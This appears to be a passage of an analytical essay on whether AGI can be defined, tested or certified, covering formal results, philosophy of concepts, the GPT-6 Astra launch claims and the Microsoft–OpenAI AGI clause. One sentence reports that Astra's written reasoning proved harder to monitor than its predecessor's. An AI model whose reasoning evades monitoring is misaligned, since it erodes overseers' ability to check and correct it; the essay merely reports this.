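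Even a score of 82% fell short of the standard for employees, which none of the models met. Hong and colleagues say that a task would be fine to automate at a score of 100%, and that staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work behind the 65% averages. An average of 65% also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to meeting that standard, since the models may have satisfied the easier rubric items first. But the averages leave out some successes, such as a basic chart-making task that Epoch AI removed because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. The staff now partly automate that step. Dropping such tasks can keep the average low however much work AI takes over, and updating a list of paid work can have the same effect.

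### Whether AGI depends on the choice of tasks

Better tests would solve this problem only if general intelligence is a property that a system either has or lacks. Majumdar argues that it isn't. His paper's central claim is that a system can be an AGI only relative to a particular mix of tasks. It writes this as

AGI(*A* | *T*, μ, Π, *B*)

Here *A* is the system and *T* is a family of tasks. The distribution μ gives the probability of each task, Π measures performance, and *B* is a budget for resources such as computing, time, and practice. A system qualifies if it meets nine requirements: breadth, adaptation to new tasks, transfer of experience, the ability to combine tasks, robustness to small changes, autonomy, use of tools, accurate confidence in its own success, and obedience to constraints.

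Breadth, for example, requires that

P(Π ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

for a task drawn at random from μ. If θ is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the system must score at least 0.8 on at least 90% of tasks. Some of the other requirements have odd consequences. Access to tools must improve the average score by a fixed amount, so a system that already gets full marks without tools can't be an AGI.

Majumdar's relativity theorem holds that the same system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof takes one task the system does well and one it does badly, and treats each as an entire distribution. This is a rather weak result, like comparing two exams with one question each, but more realistic mixtures of tasks can have the same effect. In the invented economy with bookkeepers and nurses, the system did 57.5% of the work measured by hours and about 45% measured by wages. Switching from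 hours to wages amounts to changing the distribution, μ.

To be an AGI under every distribution of a finite list of tasks, a system would have to pass every task. Majumdar shows that a system's lowest average score across all distributions equals its score on its worst task, because a distribution could contain only that task. He concludes that no absolute standard based on average performance exists. For a fixed list, however, passing every task is such a standard, although it is extremely strict and adding a task can change whether a system meets it.

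His claim that arbitrarily small changes to the mix can make a system lose its AGI status is true of a system exactly on the threshold, but the general proof only covers changes larger than δ, the failure rate that the standard allows. Suppose the standard allows 10% failures and a system fails 2% of tasks. To push it over the limit, someone would have to replace more than about 8.2% of the mix (0.08 / 0.98) with tasks it fails. A tester who worries about such changes can therefore ask for a wide margin below the limit.

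The paper also rejects definitions of AGI as the ability to learn anything, because of the no-free-lunch theorems in learning theory. These theorems show that no learner beats any other when performance is averaged equally over every possible world. A learner that expects patterns to continue does well in worlds where they continue and badly in the equally many worlds where they break. The theorems rule out learning that works equally well in all conceivable worlds, but people can't learn that way either. Legg and Hutter avoided this problem by giving simpler environments more weight, and a test of AGI can avoid it by using tasks from the real world.

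### Whether anyone can certify an AGI

Majumdar's most dramatic result is that AGI is undecidable, meaning that no program could correctly determine from the code of any given system whether it is an AGI. The proof applies Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behavior, unless all programs have that property or none do. For instance, no program can determine in every case whether another program will ever print the word "yes".

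Rice's theorem probably does not apply here, because it concerns programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's systems have limited computing and time. For a finite list of tasks, a checker could run a system on each task until the budget ran out, cover every way its random choices might go, and then calculate the results. The check would eventually finish, though it might take longer than the age of the universe.

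Even if the proof is sound, it has little bearing on practical tests, because a tester needs to judge only one system and can accept a small chance of being wrong. If a tester draws 1,000 tasks at random and the system fails 20, its true failure rate is very likely between about 1.3% and 3.1%, well below a limit of 10%. The tester can estimate this without reading the system's code. But random sampling requires a well-defined collection of tasks to draw from, and no such collection exists for "everything a person can do".

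Majumdar also concludes that AI systems could not improve themselves by certifying that each new version is an AGI. But a system could improve its successors without such a certificate by testing whether they do better on a sample of useful tasks, which is roughly how developers compare models now.

He further calls AGI timelines "category errors", because an AGI claim without a stated distribution has no definite meaning. This criticism largely doesn't apply to forecasting questions that list their tasks, or to most of the decompositions that researchers have proposed. The paper therefore supports stating conditions more than it supports abandoning them.

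### Disagreement about what matters

Another objection is that people who disagree about AGI often want different things from it, so more precise conditions won't bring them to agree. The philosopher W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) describes concepts of this kind, including art and democracy. Gallie imagined a championship that goes to the team that plays best, regardless of points. Each team has its own style and its own idea of what playing well means, and its supporters try to win others over, but there is no neutral way to decide which team plays best.

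AGI resembles this championship in some ways. The term is a mark of achievement, and companies compete to claim it. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the shared word creates an illusion of agreement about goals, and that researchers present choices about values as if they were purely technical. They recommend that researchers pursue more specific and more varied goals, and involve more people in choosing them.

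The proposals for AGI contain many choices that have reasons behind them but that no experiment could show to be correct. For example, OpenAI's charter counts a nanny's work but not a parent's, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and movement. Writing down the conditions at least lets people see these choices and object to them. Governments also have to choose whether to count people who have stopped looking for work as unemployed, and the published rate is still useful because the rule is public.

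Not all disagreement about AGI is of Gallie's kind, however. If one person means a system that can learn any human skill and another means one that can do most office work, they may be using one word for two things. Using two names would then end the argument, unless both still insisted that theirs was the real AGI, perhaps because investors, regulators or the public would react to the word.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that AI will not have sudden effects on reaching any particular level of ability. The first atomic bomb test was a milestone because anyone present could see that it had worked, and its military importance was immediate. AI affects the economy only as people build products with it and reorganize their work, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. They therefore doubt that a company's announcement of AGI should change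 what businesses or governments do.

This argument depends on an empirical claim about how AI spreads. Someone who expects AI to speed up AI research, and so quickly produce much more capable systems, has reason to think some thresholds matter a great deal. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is some evidence for that expectation. But the relevant threshold would then be the ability to do AI research, and a system could cross it without being able to do most other things. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that AGI is not a milestone, even if some narrower abilities turn out to be milestones.

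### Replacing a vague concept with a precise one

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described how scientists can work with a vague concept before everyone agrees on what it means. His method, which he called explication, is to replace the vague concept with an exact one that can be used instead for a particular purpose. For example, people once counted whales as fish, but zoologists found a narrower concept more useful because the animals it covers have much more in common. Similarly, physicists replaced "warm" with temperature.

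Carnap thought that a good replacement for a vague concept should be exact, fruitful, close enough to the original and, where possible, simple. It does not have to match ordinary usage in every case, so finding a system that a definition of AGI classifies strangely is not enough to refute the definition. But exactness alone is not enough either. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is exact but hard to use because nobody can calculate it. The AGI Score is closer to the ordinary idea and people can apply it by hand, though graders may disagree.

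Fruitfulness is the hardest of these to show. Temperature is a fruitful measure because it appears in laws that predict how gases expand and when liquids boil. An AGI measure would similarly have to predict something beyond its own tests, such as which jobs a system can do or how well it will learn a new one. Epoch AI's November results are not encouraging, since models with about the same index score did very differently at work. These results are a reason to look for a better measure, but they do not show that no measure could work.

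P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing an everyday concept with a precise one may just change the subject, since someone puzzled about the everyday concept doesn't necessarily want a scientific one. This is a danger with AGI, because a company can meet a narrow definition and then announce AGI to people who understand the term more broadly. A definition can still serve the purpose it was written for, as long as people quote it along with the result.

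Blaise Agüera y Arcas's view that early language models were already general can be read as one such definition. He and Peter Norvig, a coauthor of a leading AI textbook, set it out in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They compared those models to ENIAC, completed in 1945, which people now recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though it was slow and awkward by later standards. They argued that language models likewise became general when people could instruct them to do tasks on almost any topic, including tasks their makers had not planned for, and that later models would be better versions of something already general.

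On this view, passing a harder test shows that a system has become more skilled, not that it has become general. The comparison with ENIAC is limited, however, because mathematicians can prove that a general-purpose computer, given enough memory and time, can carry out any calculation that another computer can, and nobody has a comparable proof for language models. Epoch AI interprets the board game results as a sign that training still limits what these models can do. The definition also gives little help in choosing between current models or forecasting the next ones, because they all satisfy it.

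Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI more strictly, as AI that matches most human experts at most of the mental work people do on a computer. He acknowledges that this excludes much of what people do, including most whole jobs. By this standard he considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, because it is still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He writes that the shortfall is harder to describe now that simple errors and invented facts no longer explain it. The shortfall is presumably also harder to test for, since a tester has to be able to describe a weakness before writing a condition that would detect it.

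## Judging a claim that AGI has arrived

Mollick defines AGI before giving his verdict on Claude Fable 5.2, so anyone who disagrees can point to the part they dispute. Readers can't do that with the September 2026 announcements about GPT-6 Astra. They have to work out what Brockman and Huang were claiming, find a standard to judge the claims by, and check what anyone had measured.

### What Brockman and Huang said

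Brockman's claims varied in strength. Information Age reports that at the press briefing for Astra he called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and guessed that people looking back might date AGI to about this model. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he expected to cross "most people's AGI threshold" with the model before Astra, Astra itself or the model after it. His firmest remark, offered as a personal view, was "I do think we're there", which the AGI Society traces to the same interview.

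A claim that covers three models is hard to get wrong, and nobody has a list of most people's thresholds. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, was more careful, describing "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" without calling it AGI. Bauschard (2026) reads Brockman as making a historical claim in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* The first smartphone began an era without having every feature of today's phones, and perhaps Astra has done the same. If Brockman meant this, no test result from September could refute his claim or support it very much.

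He came closest to naming a condition when he stressed how well Astra operates a computer. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests that skill, OpenAI reports scores of 72.6% for Astra and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. If computer use were the test for AGI, Astra would be less than three points ahead of an earlier model from a competitor.

On 6 September, Huang wrote "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years," followed by "AGI has arrived" and his congratulations to OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*. But he had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March, and Kahn (2026) responded to that remark in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* by describing how little agreement there was on the term. Either Huang's standard had changed by September, or he was announcing something he had already said had happened.

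Other leaders at OpenAI gave different answers. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, notes that about a week before the launch Sam Altman said the company was not quite at AGI, though he expected it to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, thought OpenAI had come 80% of the way to AGI. Chen's figure is hard to interpret without knowing what would count as 100%.

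### What anyone had tested

The AGI Society's report of 10 September measures Astra against tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing proposed his in 1950. It draws on a survey from a 2020 conference and adds newer benchmarks. The table below covers nine of the tests. For the last five, the evidence column is based on OpenAI's launch results.

| Test | What a system has to do | Evidence on Astra |
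|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | ARC Prize ran it: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Imitation Game (Turing test) | Converse like a person | Earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't account for through its design | Earlier GPT models only |
| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | Do eight of ten | No known success, according to Marcus |
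| GAIA | Answer questions that require browsing and other tools | No result |
| Piaget-MacGyver Room | Pass any test built from a stock of objects in a room | No result |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | No result |
| Robot Student Test | Take university classes and earn a degree | No result |
| Employment Test | Do the jobs people are paid to do | Only narrower results, such as 41.4% on AutomationBench |

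According to the Society, Astra had results on several proposed components of general intelligence, but nobody had directly evaluated it on others. The gaps are largest for tests that need a body or take months. A missing result isn't a failure, and Astra might pass GAIA easily. But someone who claims that a system is general needs evidence about a wide range of abilities, and in early September much of that evidence didn't exist.

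Results from earlier GPT models are some evidence of how Astra would perform, because newer models usually do better. There are exceptions, however, and OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Turing test results also depend heavily on the setup. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a persona to adopt, and far less often when they didn't. This doesn't show how Astra would do in a different test with different instructions.

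The Society was stricter about results from other current systems. It didn't credit Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof by OpenAI's stronger internal model, since that would turn a claim about one system into a claim about everything OpenAI has. Astra does have its own results in mathematics. Mathematicians already knew that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 240 apart, and OpenAI says Astra "helped" reduce that bound to 186, which leaves open how much of the work people did.

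Models are also easy to mix up by accident. A summary at the top of Huxiu's article credits GPT-6 with 12 hours of independent work at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. Those figures match METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, a different company's model.

OpenAI's own table of scores has a subtler version of the same problem. OpenAI ran most of the tests itself and reports the highest score on each test at any level of reasoning effort. The best setting may differ between tests, so no single configuration of Astra may have achieved all the published results.

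### The conditions behind the responses

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. According to Forrester, he objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat." His own standard was the list of ten tasks from his bet with Brundage. But in a first reaction that gleem reposted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus said the model was apparently "a genuine advance." He felt vindicated that it builds symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had promoted for years.

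Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, applied a much stricter condition, that a system must match *all* human cognitive abilities. He doubted that Astra had met it, and told Information Age he was confident that someone could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such task would disprove a claim of full human parity, but not a claim based on OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform humans only at "most" valuable work.

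Rebecca Johnson, the Sydney researcher who asked which humans OpenAI had in mind, had a different kind of reason for not believing that Astra had achieved AGI. She thought no definition or measure was stable enough to judge it by. This is a good objection to Brockman's confidence, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can show whether Astra is AGI.

Among supporters, Forrester came closest to agreeing with Huang. It applied its own definition of "competent" AGI and concluded that Astra just about met it. Bauschard called Astra "proto-AGI". He thought it still had to show that it could reliably match people in every kind of real-life situation, come up with open-ended inventions, and do most paid work better than they can.

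Huxiu argues that disagreement over whether AGI has arrived is evidence that it has not, since its arrival would end the dispute. That inference about machines seems wrong to me, because people who use different definitions could keep disagreeing about any system that did not satisfy all of them.

Newer models have not settled whether AGI has arrived. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but Mollick still called Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI. The September version of Astra probably didn't meet his definition either, since it completed about half as many Remote Labor Index projects as Fable 5.2.

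### Comparing the definitions themselves

Much of this argument is about which definition should apply, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published in June 2026, proposes a way to compare definitions. Its author, J. E. Aguilera Briones, a postdoctoral researcher in Mexico, calls the procedure DAF-AGI. It rates a definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

- **Testability:** competent people can turn the definition into a test and agree on the outcome.
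- **Generality:** it requires breadth, and nobody can adjust the range of tasks after seeing a system's results.
- **Autonomy:** it states whether the system has to act by itself. Either answer is acceptable.
- **Comparison:** it specifies the people or standard that the system has to match.
- **Stability:** the rule keeps the same meaning over time, with a record of any changes.

| Definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
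|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats humans at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The ratings are deliberately not added into a total. They measure how well a definition would settle a public dispute, so a definition with a low rating may still describe intelligence accurately.

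A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who would gain from a verdict, who certifies that a system meets the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise the definition. Aguilera Briones says that having an interest doesn't make someone wrong. TechSpot (2026) remarked that Huang sounded as if he was trying to sell more chips. The audit would record Nvidia's interest in those sales, but the stronger objection to his claim is that he gave no evidence for it.

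The paper demonstrates the procedure on an invented but familiar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can pass under the first definition in the table if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough. It fails under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which uses the same well-educated adult but requires a match in all ten domains. It also fails on learning efficiency, and the systems are only "Emerging" under DeepMind's levels. The result is indeterminate under the charter, for lack of evidence that AI could replace most labor.

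Those verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and at least one should be reconsidered. For learning efficiency, the paper cited a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 95%. ARC Prize still doesn't consider that enough for AGI, but a low score on this benchmark is no longer a reason to reject the claim. Astra's low score on the Remote Labor Index does count against it under the charter.

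Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria, did all the scoring and composed the test claim, and accepts that the exercise shows only that the framework is coherent. Other people might well give different ratings, but nobody has checked. For example, Aguilera Briones rates the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues "high" for testability, but a second scorer could reasonably choose "partial", because Hendrycks and colleagues admit that different graders may reach different totals.

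### When AGI was worth money

For several years, Microsoft could have lost rights to OpenAI's future technology if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its commitments eventually reached $13 billion. In return, it received rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI said on its website that its board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licenses covered only technology from before then. Huxiu describes this limit as a safeguard for OpenAI's mission, on the reasoning that AGI would be too important for one company to own.

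| Terms | How the parties would establish AGI | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board decides | Microsoft gets no rights to the AGI |
| 2023, as reported | A further test: AI that could generate about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's exclusive rights end |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | Microsoft's exclusivity and share of revenue end |
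| April 2026 | They no longer need to | Nothing: the license runs to 2032 and the revenue share to 2030 |

The original arrangement let OpenAI decide a question in which it had a large financial interest. The profit test reduced that problem because accountants can check profits more easily than anyone can check intelligence. But profit is a poor sign of general intelligence, as Hendrycks and colleagues' iPhone example shows. If the condition was that a system *could* earn $100 billion, someone would also have had to forecast its sales.

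Creating the panel took the final decision away from OpenAI. In their joint announcement of October 2025, the companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what test it would use, so the experts could have had the same argument as Forrester and Marcus, with billions of dollars at stake. The announcement also made the decision matter less by extending Microsoft's license to models built after AGI. In February 2026, Huxiu reports, the companies said that the contract's definition and procedure for AGI were unchanged. They amended the agreement again two months later.

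Nobody outside the companies knows why they dropped the trigger. Huxiu and Aguilera Briones both decline to guess, and there are plenty of ordinary commercial reasons for wanting fixed dates. Still, two well-advised companies changed how they would handle AGI twice in about six months, and finished with terms that don't require anyone to recognize it. A fixed date can't be disputed, but it also doesn't serve the purpose that Huxiu attributes to the original clause, since Microsoft's rights now last until 2032 even if OpenAI builds something that everyone agrees is AGI.

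The timing of Brockman's remarks also matters. A formal declaration by OpenAI in January 2026 would have gone to the panel, but by September a declaration no longer had that effect. Roytburg reported that the stock market reacted little to Huang's declaration.

### Who gets to decide

Developers know the most about their models because they can see the training data, the failed runs and the models they haven't released. They also profit from good news about their models, although they don't always decide in their own favor. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety rules, which meant adding safeguards and having the model refuse some advanced security work. But OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision under those rules, with advice from an internal group, so outsiders have to trust the company when it decides that a model has *not*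 crossed a threshold.

A contract panel can be more independent, but it is accountable to the parties who appoint it. The public could not have inspected the whole agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft or appealed the panel's verdict.

The owner of a test can keep questions private and run every model in the same way. ARC Prize did both, and it was willing to disappoint OpenAI by declining to call Astra AGI. But it still controls the test's design and scoring rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five metrics after Astra's launch. Such corrections are normal and usually welcome, but anyone who had tied a payment or a regulation to the results would need to know which version counted. ARC Prize also has authority only over its test, so it can certify a score on ARC-AGI-3 but can't settle what that score means for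 AGI.

Forecasting sites such as Metaculus publish their criteria for AGI years in advance and don't sell AI models. But their administrators depend on public evidence and can't make a developer run a test. Their decisions determine forecasters' scores but have little other effect.

A public body could have the power to demand evidence for a claim of AGI and the duty to explain its decision, but none had that role when Astra launched. Constantin reports that the American review Brockman cited was voluntary and did not amount to advance clearance. Europe had no check before release. Regulators may not want the role. The EU's AI Act avoids the term "AGI" and applies extra duties to general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. It presumes such risks when training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which is a crude measure but one a regulator can apply without deciding what intelligence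 is.

Most governments have even less influence, because companies and researchers elsewhere write the definitions and tests they use. Aguilera Briones gives the example of Latin America, where 19 countries produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of its investment in AI. He argues that a country should be able to examine an imported standard, challenge it and refuse a revision, which requires trained analysts but not a domestic AI industry. He doesn't think each country should write its own definition of AGI, because shared standards let countries compare results and save small states the expense of maintaining their own. He also thinks handing the definition to a national ministry or a favored local company would not be enough, since they have interests too and should be subject to the same audit.
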